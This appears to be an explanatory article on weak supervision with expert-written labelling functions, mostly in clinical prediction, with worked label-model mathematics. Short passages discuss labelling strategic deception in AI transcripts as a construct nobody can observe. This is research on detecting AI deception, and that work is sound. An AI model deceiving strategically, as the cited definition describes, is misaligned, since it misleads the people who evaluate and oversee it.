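# Weak supervision with expert-written proxy labels, in clinical prediction and in labelling AI behaviour

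## Proxy labels and the kinds of missing ground truth

Weak supervision trains a predictive model when correct answers are scarce or missing. Ordinary supervised learning needs a label for every training case, usually one that a person assigned after looking at the case. In weak supervision, experts write rules that a program applies to label the cases, a statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is, and a second model learns from the combined labels. Researchers use the method on hospital records, medical images and text. People who evaluate AI systems lack labels for some of the same reasons as clinical researchers.

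Some surgical patients breathe too weakly because of the opioids they receive for pain. This complication, opioid-induced respiratory depression, is rare, and no administrative code identifies it easily. Jeffery, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Noisy Labels as Weak Learners to Identify Incompletely Ascertainable Outcomes*, studied it using the records of 52,861 post-operative visits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One clue in the record is naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids. But clinicians also give naloxone to confused patients to find out whether opioids are the cause, and someone who reads the chart later may not be able to tell whether the drug helped. Researchers have variously defined the complication by naloxone use, shallow breathing, carbon dioxide in the blood or low oxygen, and published incidence figures range from 0.1 to 26.9 percent. Anyone who wants to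 train a model to predict the complication must first decide which evidence in the record will stand for it.

An evaluator might have several thousand transcripts from an AI system and want to know which of them contain deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome. A false sentence in a transcript may be part of such an attempt, but the same sentence could also come from a role assigned by the prompt or a reflex learned in training.

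### Construct, proxy label and reference label

A construct here is the thing one wants to know about a case, such as respiratory depression or deception. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, took the term from the quantitative social sciences, where it covers abstractions such as socioeconomic status that researchers must infer from what they can observe. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI and argue that evaluating such systems is a social science measurement problem.

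A proxy label is a recorded or computed label used in place of a construct that nobody observed. For example, a naloxone order is a proxy label for respiratory depression. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write *Y\** for the construct and *Y* for the proxy, and point out that choosing *Y* amounts to a measurement model, a claim about how the two are linked, even if nobody writes it down. Testing on held-out data cannot check this claim, because *Y\** is missing there too. A good score shows only that the model predicts *Y*. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the oracle test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A model that predicted naloxone orders perfectly would be predicting each ward's prescribing habits as well as its emergencies.

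Such proxies usually arise because institutions record what their own work requires, not because anyone was careless. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that much health data exists to support insurance billing, which is how the cost of care became a proxy for the need for care in widely used tools.

A reference label is the best available judgement of the construct for one case, such as the verdict of an expert who has read the whole chart, but it may be wrong. Medicine has settled terms for this. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic tests, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and keeps "gold standard" for a method that is error-free. Few methods are. In dermatology, doctors treat the examination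 of tissue under a microscope as the gold standard, yet it achieves only moderate agreement, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025).

A labeller's sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that it marks positive, and its specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that both vary with the mix of patients and the definition of the reference standard. An expert rule that works in one hospital may therefore have a different sensitivity in another.

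### Label noise and label bias

Label noise is error unrelated to the features of the case, while label bias is error that varies systematically with those features, such as a patient's race or the writing style of an AI answer. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors fall evenly on both sides, the average of many readings converges on the true height. If single readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.2 cm, and the average of 10,000 has one of 0.02 cm. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million of these reports therefore gives a precise figure that is too high, and it exaggerates the difference between the sexes.

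With yes-or-no labels, even purely random errors may not cancel out. The share of cases a labeller marks positive equals sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). The table applies this formula to two invented groups of patients, with a specificity of 95 percent in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the complication | 10% | 20% |
| Share labelled positive, sensitivity 80% in both groups | 12.5% | 20% |
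| Share labelled positive, sensitivity 80% in A and 40% in B | 12.5% | 12% |

With noise alone, the labelled share is too high for group A, and it matches the true rate in group B only because missed cases and false alarms happen to be equally many there. Group B still comes out at greater risk, as it will whenever the labeller beats chance, and anyone who knows the labeller's sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rates. More records help here by reducing the scatter around 12.5 and 20 percent. The last row shows what might happen if nurses wrote shorter notes about group B, so that a rule searching the notes missed more of its cases. The order of the groups is now reversed. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error of each rate is about one percentage point, and nobody would notice a gap of half a point. With 100,000 in each group, it falls to about a tenth of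 a point, and the analyst would wrongly conclude, with some confidence, that group A is at greater risk.

Guerdan and colleagues connect this to two older terms from measurement theory, with reliability roughly corresponding to variance and validity to bias. The weak-supervision literature tends to call any imperfect label "noisy". Jeffery and colleagues, for example, use "noisy labels" both for experts' rules of thumb and for ready-made proxies that merely correlate with the truth. This usage hides the fact that a rule repeats its mistake on every case that meets its condition, whereas a tired reviewer makes scattered mistakes. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) notes that programmed heuristics may show biases and correlations more systematically than human annotators do.

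### Five reasons for missing labels

Sometimes true labels can be obtained but are too expensive to collect for every case. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* concerns older patients who may lack the capacity to make decisions about their own care. Experts could judge this chart by chart, but the work is slow, so the project used rules based on vital signs, triage scores, mode of arrival and the patient's complaint. This is the easiest kind of missing ground truth to work with, because a team can still pay for a few hundred expert reviews and use them as reference labels.

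Spending more on labelling helps less when the outcome is rare or late. *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences* deals with a heart defect that is uncommon and underdiagnosed in medical records, so a search of the records will miss some of the few cases. Only two of the first 50 visits that Jeffery and colleagues set aside for developing rules contained the complication, although they had over-sampled visits that an official safety indicator flagged. A model of a late outcome, such as ten-year survival, has to learn from patients whom doctors treated at least ten years ago, under the medicine of that time.

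A third obstacle arises when the outcome is visible only for people who were tested or treated. For example, a laboratory confirms an infection only in patients whose doctor ordered the test. Statisticians call these selective labels. Treatment also changes the outcome itself. A record shows what happened under the doctor's decision, and reading more charts does not reveal what would have happened under the alternative. Treatment can even make a proxy diverge from its construct. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving the patient's health.

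Sometimes competent experts look at the same evidence and disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 judgements in which physicians decided whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the judgements. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Giving reviewers better information would probably resolve some disagreements, but this factor explains only about 3 percent of the variance in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.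 Evaluators commonly take a majority vote. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes an alternative, which is to keep the disagreement as a probability and score models against that.

Deception belongs to the hardest group, in which nobody can observe the construct. Experts could all agree about a transcript and still be agreeing only about its wording. Smith and colleagues argue that the label depends on claims about the system's beliefs and goals, and that for current language models the facts may not settle those claims. More money, time or reviewers can improve a proxy, but they do not produce a reference label like the one a chart review supplies.

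Ground truth can also be missing for several reasons at once. The hospital's complication is rare and slow to confirm by chart review, reviewers may disagree about it, and a nurse can alter it by giving naloxone in time.

### The pipeline and its origins

The method runs in five steps. Experts first write labelling functions, small programs or rules that each give a case a label or abstain; a function's coverage is the share of cases it labels. Jeffery and colleagues ended up with 14, drawing on medication records, phrases in clinical notes and billing codes. Running all the functions on all the cases produces the label matrix, a table of votes with one row per case and one column per function. When the cases are AI transcripts, a column may hold the votes of an LLM judge, a large language model that an evaluator uses to label or score another system's output. Next, the label model estimates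 each function's accuracy from the votes and combines the votes into a probability for each case. Many label models rely on conditional independence, the assumption that, given the true label, different functions make unrelated errors. The end model then learns to predict those probabilities, or labels derived from them, from the features of the case, so it can give an answer where every labelling function abstained and can run at a hospital that has never used them. Finally, someone checks the result against reference labels, which at Vanderbilt came from reviewers independent of the research team who judged 599 visits.

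Part of this design comes from crowdsourcing, where many paid workers label the same items and an analyst must work out which workers to trust without an answer key. Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this in 1979. Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*, point out that the same mathematics applies if each labelling function is treated as a worker. However, weak supervision uses a handful of rules that each label a large part of the data, rather than many workers who each label a few items.

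The other root is distant supervision. *Snorkel*, a paper on a widely cited software package of that name, describes it as aligning an outside knowledge base with the input data to obtain training labels. For example, if a database lists two people as married, a program can label every news sentence that names them both as a statement of their marriage. Some of these labels will be wrong, because a sentence may only report the couple's arrival at a film premiere. Early work treated such labels as correct. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) dropped that assumption and let users supply several sources of labels, which could overlap, contradict each other or abstain. In its example, which concerns sentences about genes and diseases, one function looks up a database, another applies a rule of thumb with wider coverage and lower accuracy, and a third mixes the two. The method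 treats each source's labels as a column of votes and estimates each source's accuracy. The paper named this approach data programming; later authors often call it programmatic weak supervision.

Some writers also use "weak supervision" to mean semi-supervised learning, which starts from a small set of true labels and spreads them to a large set of unlabelled cases by assuming, for instance, that similar cases tend to share a label. Programmatic weak supervision starts from many labels that nobody fully trusts. In practice the two overlap, since experts usually read some cases while writing their rules, and Jeffery and colleagues added 90 manually reviewed visits to the training data of their end model. If a construct such as deception has no true labels, a semi-supervised method has no labels to spread, but a set of rules will still produce a probability for every case.

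## How experts write labelling functions

Most labelling functions are short, and each usually tests for one clue that an expert would notice when reading the case. *Snorkel* gives an example for sentences that mention both a chemical and a disease. If "causes" appears between them, the function returns true when the chemical comes first and false when the disease comes first. Otherwise, it abstains.

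Keyword patterns like this one are the most common type. Other functions apply a threshold to a measurement, such as the number of days a patient spent on a ventilator. A third type looks the case up in a reference source. For the same chemical sentences, *Snorkel* uses a toxicology database. One function votes true for pairs listed under "causes", and another votes false for pairs listed under "treats". They are separate functions because parts of a database can differ in accuracy. Another model's output can also serve as a vote, even if that model covers only some cases or was trained on different data. Rules can also use a model's output as input. In the aortic valve project, software first outlined the aorta in heart scans, and a cardiologist then wrote rules about the outlines.

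The functions below paraphrase three rules that Jeffery and colleagues wrote for opioid-induced respiratory depression. CASE means the complication occurred during the visit, and CONTROL means it did not.

```
naloxone(visit):
    if the patient received no naloxone:                  CONTROL
    if "improved" or "alert" appears near the drug name:  CASE
    if "no response" appears near the drug name:          CONTROL
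    otherwise:                                            ABSTAIN

ventilation(visit):
    if the patient spent 4 or more days on a ventilator:  CONTROL
    otherwise:                                            ABSTAIN

mental_status(visit):
    if the notes do not mention altered mental status:    ABSTAIN
    if the patient also had sepsis or a heart attack:     ABSTAIN
    otherwise:                                            CASE
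```

The first function ends by abstaining if the notes do not describe the dose's effect. This is an assumption, because the published rule does not specify a vote for that case.

Deciding when a function should abstain takes clinical judgement. Another Vanderbilt rule votes CASE if the notes mention pinpoint pupils, a sign of opioid overdose, and abstains if they do not. Abstaining is sensible here because doctors may not record normal pupils. But the naloxone function votes CONTROL on every visit without the drug. This is correct only if every patient with the complication received naloxone, so it will be wrong for a patient whose doctor just stopped the opioid. Other functions that vote CASE when the notes mention reducing or withholding opioids may outvote it.

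### Reading a label matrix

The table shows how these three functions and the pinpoint-pupils rule would vote on six invented visits. A dash marks an abstention.

| Visit | Naloxone | Ventilation | Mental status | Pinpoint pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confused, pinpoint pupils, improved after naloxone | CASE | – | CASE | CASE |
| 2. Uneventful recovery, no naloxone | CONTROL | – | – | – |
| 3. Confused from alcohol withdrawal, no naloxone | CONTROL | – | CASE | – |
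| 4. Sepsis, no response to naloxone, six days on a ventilator | CONTROL | CONTROL | – | – |
| 5. Received naloxone, effect not described | – | – | – | – |
| 6. Improved after naloxone, later five days on a ventilator with pneumonia | CASE | CONTROL | – | – |

The naloxone function votes on five of the six visits, so its coverage is 83 percent. Coverage is 33 percent each for the ventilation and mental status functions, and 17 percent for the pinpoint pupils function. Overlap is the share of visits with at least two votes, which is four of six here. Conflict is the share of visits on which two functions give different labels, which is two of six (visits 3 and 6).

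Overlap matters because the label model learns only from agreement and disagreement between labelling functions. Both conflicts in the table are ties, which a label model can break if it estimates that one function is more accurate than the other, but a majority vote cannot. Visit 5 has no votes, so only the end model can make a prediction specific to that visit.

### Respiratory depression at Vanderbilt

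The 52,861 visits came from 44,999 adults. The lead expert, a critical care nurse and informaticist, drafted the first rules from the 50 development visits, two of which were cases. The team then ran a provisional label model on the training visits, picked the 20 with the highest probabilities, and added ten to the development set and ten to a separate validation set. They repeated this until the expert had read four extra batches of ten, which contained six, one, nine and nine cases. After the batch with only one case, the expert revised the rules to correct overfitting. Later, a focus group of clinicians and informaticists suggested more rules.

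The final 14 functions fall into three groups according to the votes they can give.

| Possible votes | What the function looks for |
|---|---|
| CASE or CONTROL | whether the patient received naloxone and whether it worked; whether words for an ineffective dose outnumber words for an effective one |
| CASE only | narcotic overdose; low oxygen mentioned near an opioid; reducing opioids; withholding opioids; altered mental status without another explanation; pinpoint pupils |
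| CONTROL only | four or more days of ventilation; codes for respiratory failure together with ventilation; no note titled "Respiratory Care"; no pain medication; the phrase "no acute events" without signs of an emergency; no supporting keywords at all |

Eleven of the 14 labelling functions search the notes for particular words. The two naloxone functions search for the same words, so a misleading phrase is likely to cause errors in both.

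The independent reviewers found five cases among the 599 test visits. The end model flagged 19 visits, including all five cases, so its positive predictive value (the share of flagged visits that were true cases) was 26 percent. A majority vote of the 14 functions also caught all five but flagged 25 visits. The official safety indicator for respiratory failure after surgery, the nearest existing alternative, flagged 196 and caught four. The functions were clearly better than the indicator for choosing which charts a person should read.

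The sensitivity of 100 percent is very uncertain because it rests on five patients. A classifier that catches 80 percent of cases would catch five out of five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With so few cases, one disputed label also matters more. Two reviewers disagreed about one visit with nobody to break the tie, and the research team later classed it as a case. The positive predictive value may not apply to the whole cohort, because the test set included every visit that the safety indicator flagged among patients with genetic data but only a sample of their other visits. The complication is therefore probably rarer in the whole cohort than in the test set.

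Jeffery (2021), in *Identification and Prediction of Incompletely Ascertainable, Rare Healthcare Outcomes*, used the labels for two further projects. One was a clinical prediction model, whose task is harder than the end model's because it must forecast the complication instead of recognising it in the notes afterwards. It performed no better than chance, which Jeffery attributes to limited data. The result shows that finding past cases well does not guarantee the ability to predict new ones, but it does not show that the labels were bad.

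The other project searched the genome for variants associated with the complication, using 14 cases and 1,877 controls of European ancestry. It found some statistically significant associations, particularly when it used the label model's probability as a continuous trait instead of a yes-or-no label. Fourteen cases are very few for such a search, and Jeffery calls the study under-powered. If those cases came straight from the classifier and its positive predictive value held, only about four of the 14 patients would have had the complication. The continuous trait avoids a cut-off, but a patient can also score high because of sepsis or a muddled chart, so a variant associated with the score might have nothing to do with breathing.

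### Sentence patterns and medical terminologies

Some constructs are easier to capture because they concern what a note states, not what happened in the patient's body. In *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, Yoo, Viggiano and colleagues (2024) looked for patients whose watch or other wearable device had flagged atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, before a doctor diagnosed it. No hospital billing code covers this. The team collected 56,924 Stanford notes that mentioned a wearable and wrote eight labelling functions. One matched words from a dictionary, and the other seven used grammar to match sentence patterns such as "wearable notified AF" or "AF noted on wearable". The list of terms for the condition had to include "a-fib", "irreg heart beat" and many other spellings.

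Each rule had fairly high precision (positive predictive value) but missed most positives, so its recall (sensitivity) was low. The rule "per wearable, patient had AF" had a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 22 percent. Even the most productive rule, "wearable notified AF", had a recall of only 42 percent. Together, the eight rules had a recall of 72 percent and a precision of 84 percent. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.77 for the combined rules and 0.83 for the end model.

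These scores are probably somewhat too high. Yoo and colleagues drew their 600 test notes only from notes in which a word such as "alert", "notify" or "show" appeared within 30 characters of the device's name. This removed boilerplate but also favoured the kind of sentence the rules were written to match. The team then used the test notes to choose among versions of both models. In addition, a patient who never told a doctor about the warning would not appear in the notes.

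Writing patterns by hand is slow, and medicine already has large vocabularies that experts compiled for other purposes. *Ontology-driven weak supervision for clinical entity classification in electronic health records* (Fries, Steinberg and colleagues, 2021) describes Trove, a system that turns these vocabularies into labelling functions. Most of the vocabularies come from the Unified Medical Language System, which combines hundreds of medical terminologies. The user decides which categories of concept count as, say, a disease, and Trove then uses each selected terminology to vote on the words in a text. The terminologies with the widest coverage become separate functions, and Trove merges the rest into one. The table compares F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for end models trained on different labels.

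| What the model must find | Terminologies and other ready-made lists | With added hand-written rules | Expert hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Diseases | 78.3 | 79.9 | 84.5 |
| Disorders in clinical notes | 69.1 | 76.3 | 79.6 |
| Drugs in clinical notes | 79.2 | 88.3 | 93.2 |

The vocabularies alone came within four points of hand labels for chemicals but fell 14 points short for drugs. Eleven extra rules closed most of the drug gap, but part of this gain came from matching the benchmark's conventions. Its guidelines excluded drugs that a patient had taken only in the past or had not taken, so Fries and colleagues wrote rules to leave those out. A hospital checking for drug interactions might want the same exclusions, but one studying past exposure would not.

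Adding a vocabulary can make a majority vote less accurate. When the team added one that recognised more chemicals but was right for only 65 percent of the words it labelled, the vote's F1 score fell from 81.6 to 79.8. The full pipeline, which weighted the sources by estimated accuracy, improved with the same addition.

### How much expert time the rules save

The most quoted evidence that rules save time comes from a user study in *Snorkel*. Experts who wrote labelling functions built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models performed 45.5 percent better on average. The participants were 15 researchers with biomedical projects who were invited to a workshop. All could program in Python, but most had little or no experience of extracting information from text. After instruction, they had 2.5 hours in total to write functions for finding married couples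 in news sentences. For comparison, the organisers drew random sets of 2,500 labels that paid online workers had produced for the same task. Each set represented about seven hours of work at ten seconds a label. Models trained on labels from the participants' functions had an average F1 score of 30.4, against 20.9 for models trained on the hand labels.

The speed figure is seven hours divided by 2.5 hours. The organisers fixed both times, and nobody measured how long either approach took to reach the same quality. The seven hours matched the length of the workshop day, including the lessons, so the saving applies to someone who already knows how to write the rules. The 45.5 percent improvement comes from the ratio of the two F1 scores, and it depends on the sample of hand-labelled sets. With 55 random sets instead of 15, the average F1 score for hand labelling rose to 22.5, which would reduce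 the improvement to about 35 percent.

Individual results also varied widely, from 12.0 to 48.7. Eight of 14 participants matched or beat the models trained on hand-labelled data, while the software's developers scored 54.2 with their own rules. The study is good evidence that scientists with some programming skill can learn to write useful rules within a day. But the participants were experts in biomedicine and the task was about marriages, so the study does not measure how much time a cardiologist, for example, would save on a cardiology problem.

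Participants wrote a median of ten labelling functions, with a median length of two lines, and on average 58 percent of the functions were keyword patterns. The participants with the lowest scores tended to have few votes for the negative label. The best performers wrote one or two functions that marked many cases negative and several fairly accurate ones for positives. People find it unnatural to explain why two names in a sentence do not belong to a married couple, so they tend to leave such rules out.

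### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can now write many of these rules. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents EXPONA, a system that gives a language model a description of the task and the possible labels, and prompts it to write short programs that look for words suggesting a particular label. According to Lam and colleagues, rules from earlier systems of this kind are often shallow and generalise poorly, so EXPONA adds two other sorts of function. Some are small classifiers that learn from word frequencies and abstain unless they are confident, and others use a pretrained model's representation of meaning. The system then discards functions whose estimated accuracy or coverage is too low.

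On 11 text classification benchmarks, EXPONA labelled 98.9 percent of cases, against 78.6 to 95.1 percent for earlier automated methods. End models trained on its labels had F1 scores 3 to 46 percent higher in relative terms. But EXPONA needs a small set of true labels to train its classifiers and filter the rules. Such labels are easy to obtain for many of the benchmark tasks, such as sorting news by topic or reviews by sentiment. With a set like Vanderbilt's first 50 visits, every estimate of how well a rule finds cases would be based on two patients.

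*DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a person involved throughout. Users fill in a form instead of writing code, stating the labels, the phrases that point to each one and how to combine the matches. The system then selects the texts on which its model is least confident or the labelling functions disagree most. A language model analyses these texts and suggests corrected labels or better rules, which the user can accept or ignore. The system was at least as accurate as Snorkel, direct labelling by GPT-3.5 Turbo and a tool for labelling texts one by one, and it took substantially less time. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already several generations old by 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current model would do by itself.

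Li and colleagues give two reasons for keeping human oversight. Labels from language models can be unreliable or inconsistent, and people who rely on them too much may stop noticing mistakes. Newer models may produce more reliable labels, but their more convincing suggestions could also make mistakes easier to miss. In both systems a person still defines the labels and supplies or corrects some of them. A model can list 50 ways of writing that naloxone worked, but someone who knows how the hospital's doctors use the drug has to decide whether a visit without it should count as a CONTROL.

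### Where rule writing goes wrong

Experts can write rules only about what the record contains, and they favour what is easy to put into words. The Vanderbilt database held few notes by nurses. Jeffery and colleagues think it unlikely that a nurse would document the complication when the prescriber did not, but they could not check. To judge whether naloxone had worked, they also tried comparing the meaning of whole passages with known examples. This failed, so the final rules relied on keywords. Timing is also hard to capture in rules. Fries and colleagues wrote 27 functions to work out when a recorded event had happened, mostly from nearby dates and other cues in the text. The resulting model scored 13.3 points below one trained on hand labels.

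A rule that is easy to state is often too general. *Rule-Enhanced Active Learning for Semi-Automated Weak Supervision* notes that a rule can misfire on language in so many ways that listing them all may be impractical. At Vanderbilt, one false alarm in the validation set was a patient who had taken naloxone by mouth, probably for constipation. Another was a patient who had received it before reaching the hospital, after using opioids at home.

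Small development sets make such gaps hard to see. Suppose one in ten patients with a complication shows it in an unusual way. A development set with two cases then has an 81 percent chance (0.9²) of containing no such patient. With 27 cases, the number the Vanderbilt expert had eventually read, the chance would fall to about 6 percent if the cases were a random sample. But 25 of them came from visits to which the provisional label model had given its highest probabilities. A patient whom every rule missed would have had a low probability and would probably never have reached the expert. The team enriched the validation set in the same way, so finding no missed cases there is weak evidence that the rules missed few elsewhere.

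Rules also depend on the documentation habits of the hospital where experts wrote them. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* describes a rule that treats any implant complication under the heading "Past Medical History" as not currently present. The rule works only where doctors use that heading and keep it for old problems. In one of Vanderbilt's false alarms, naloxone appeared repeatedly because staff had copied medication lists from one progress note into the next. The function that votes CONTROL when a visit has no note titled "Respiratory Care" would vote CONTROL on every visit, including the true cases, at a hospital where respiratory therapists record their work in a different form.

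## Estimating accuracy from agreement

The simplest way to turn a row of the label matrix into one label is a majority vote, which counts every vote equally and ignores abstentions. It works well when the labelling functions are about equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If three such functions are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, because it fails only when at least two of them err on the same case. Shin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Universalizing Weak Supervision*, point out that estimating accuracies is unnecessary under these conditions.

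A majority vote does badly when one good rule is combined with several poor ones. Suppose one rule is right 95 percent of the time and four others are right half the time. The majority of the five is then right only 67 percent of the time. An analyst who knew the accuracies could do better with Bayes' theorem. If the two classes are equally common and errors are unrelated, a vote from a rule with accuracy α multiplies the odds of the label it votes for by α / (1 − α). The good rule multiplies the odds by 19, and the other four leave them unchanged. But α is hard to find when nobody has the true labels.

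How much weighting helps depends partly on the average number of votes per case, which *Snorkel* calls label density. If most cases have one vote or none, weights seldom change the result. If most cases have very many votes and the functions are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right. Weights matter most in between, where a case often has a few conflicting votes. In five applications with densities from 1.2 to 2.3, weights estimated without true labels raised label accuracy over a majority vote by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points, with the largest gain in a radiology task. Part of the gain comes from breaking ties, because the comparison counts a tied majority vote as wrong. Density is a rough guide at best. Two applications had a density of 1.2, but one gained 0.1 points and the other, which used health records, gained 2.8.

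### Alternating between labels and error rates

When an analyst runs three non-abstaining rules on a very large number of cases, the label matrix shows how often each pattern of votes occurs.

| Pattern of votes | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| All three rules agree | 51% |
| Rule 3 disagrees with the other two | 23% |
| Rule 2 disagrees with the other two | 15% |
| Rule 1 disagrees with the other two | 11% |

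With the true labels, the analyst could simply count each rule's errors. With the error rates, the analyst could compute a probability for each label. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method starts without either and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Take provisional labels, for example from a majority vote.
2. Treat them as true and work out each rule's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to compute a probability for every case.
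4. Work out the error rates again, counting a case with a probability of 70 percent as 0.7 of a positive and 0.3 of a negative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation. For the three rules, suppose both classes are equally common and each rule is equally accurate in both. Rule 1 agrees with the majority in 89 percent of cases (51 + 23 + 15), rule 2 in 85 percent and rule 3 in 77 percent. These first estimates are too high for rules 2 and 3, because each rule's own vote helps decide the majority it is scored against.

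With these accuracies, when rule 1 disagrees with the other two rules, there is a 70 percent probability that the other two are right. Each such case therefore counts as 0.3 of a success for rule 1, whereas the majority vote counted it as a failure. After one round of steps 3 and 4, the estimated accuracies are 87.8, 82.4 and 72.4 percent. After three more rounds they are 88.4, 81.2 and 70.4 percent, and further rounds bring them slowly towards 90, 80 and 70 percent, the values that reproduce the table exactly.

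Dawid and Skene's full model estimates a separate sensitivity and specificity for each labeller, so a rule can be more accurate in one class than in the other. The model also estimates the share of positive cases. Suppose 10 percent of cases are positive, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. A rule with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent votes positive, which multiplies the odds by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Another rule, with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, votes negative, which multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44. The resulting odds are 0.79 to 1, a probability of 44 percent.

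The procedure can need many rounds, and its result may depend on the starting point. In the example, accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent fit the votes exactly as well as 90, 80 and 70 percent, because swapping the names of the two classes leaves every agreement unchanged. Starting from a majority vote leads to the higher accuracies, but this amounts to assuming that the rules are mostly right.

### The data programming model

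Expert-written rules abstain far more often than the three invented ones. Ratner and colleagues therefore model each labelling function with a coverage β, the probability that it votes, and an accuracy α, the probability that a vote is right. In the simplest version, both classes are equally common and the functions vote independently once the true label is fixed. The probability of a row of votes given that label is then a product with one factor for each function.

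| What the function does | Factor |
|---|---|
| Votes for the true label | β × α |
| Votes for the other label | β × (1 − α) |
| Abstains | 1 − β |

For a given true label, the probability of the whole row is the product of these factors. Suppose three functions have accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent and coverages of 50, 40 and 30 percent. On one case the first votes yes, the second votes no and the third abstains. If the true label is yes, the product is (0.5 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.2) × 0.7 = 0.0252. If the true label is no, the product is (0.5 × 0.1) × (0.4 × 0.8) × 0.7 = 0.0112. The probability of yes is 0.0252 / (0.0252 + 0.0112), or 69 percent.

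The true label is unknown, so the probability of seeing this row at all is half of each product added together, 0.0182. Multiplying such sums over all the rows gives the likelihood of the label matrix, and in symbols its logarithm is:

log-likelihood = Σ over cases of log [ ½ P(votes | yes) + ½ P(votes | no) ]

Ratner and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts α and β in many small steps, to search for the values that make this as large as possible. Coverage (β) is easy to estimate by counting how often a function votes. Accuracy (α) has to be estimated from the overlaps. A function that often contradicts several others that agree among themselves ends up with a low α.

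The coverages cancel in the calculation of the 69 percent, so an abstention has no effect on the probability. They cancel because the model gives each function the same β in both classes, which does not suit many clinical rules. Vanderbilt's pinpoint-pupils rule can only vote CASE, so an abstention from it is weak evidence for CONTROL. The simple model fits such a function poorly, because it implies that a function that votes CASE should sometimes vote CONTROL. Ratner and colleagues also describe a more general form with extra terms, which can represent any set of functions whose votes are independent given the label, including one-sided ones, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same votes.

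The paper compares data programming with the practice it was meant to replace. For three tasks that extract relations from text, developers had put their rules in a fixed order and used the first label that any rule returned. Experts often needed weeks or longer to get the order right. Data programming used the same rules without anyone ranking them by hand, and it raised the end model's F1 score modestly, by 0.5 to 4.9 points depending on the task and the type of model.

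### Three rules and three equations

With enough independent rules, an analyst can also calculate the accuracies directly, without iterating. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this the triplet method and credits earlier crowdsourcing work with an equivalent calculation for workers who never abstain.

Write a yes as +1 and a no as −1, both for the votes and for the true label *Y*. The product vote × *Y* is then +1 when a rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product for rule *i* is

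a_i = E[vote_i × *Y*] = 2α_i − 1

so a coin toss has a value of 0 and a perfect rule has a value of 1. Nobody can compute this average directly, because *Y* is missing. But the product of two votes is visible. It is +1 when the rules agree and −1 when they disagree, so its average is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. Since *Y* × *Y* is always 1, inserting it changes nothing:

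vote_i × vote_j = (vote_i × *Y*) × (vote_j × *Y*)

Now suppose that whether one rule is right is unrelated to whether the other is right. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages:

E[vote_i × vote_j] = a_i × a_j

Two rules give one equation with two unknowns. Agreement in 74 percent of cases, for example, fits accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, but also 98 and 75 percent. A third rule adds one unknown and two equations. If E12 stands for the average product of votes 1 and 2, and likewise for the other pairs, then E12 × E13 = a_1² × a_2 × a_3. Dividing by E23 = a_2 × a_3 leaves only a_1², and so

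|a_1| = √(E12 × E13 / E23)

In the invented example, rules 1 and 2 agree in 74 percent of cases (51 + 23), rules 1 and 3 in 66 percent, and rules 2 and 3 in 62 percent. The average products are 0.48 (0.74 − 0.26), 0.32 and 0.24. For rule 1 this gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90 percent. The same calculation gives 0.6 for rule 2 and 0.4 for rule 3, which are accuracies of 80 and 70 percent.

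These accuracies turn each pattern of votes into a probability. A vote from rule 1 multiplies the odds by 9, one from rule 2 by 4 and one from rule 3 by 7/3.

| Pattern of votes | Share of cases | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules agree | 51% | 98.8% |
| Rule 3 disagrees | 23% | 94% |
| Rule 2 disagrees | 15% | 84% |
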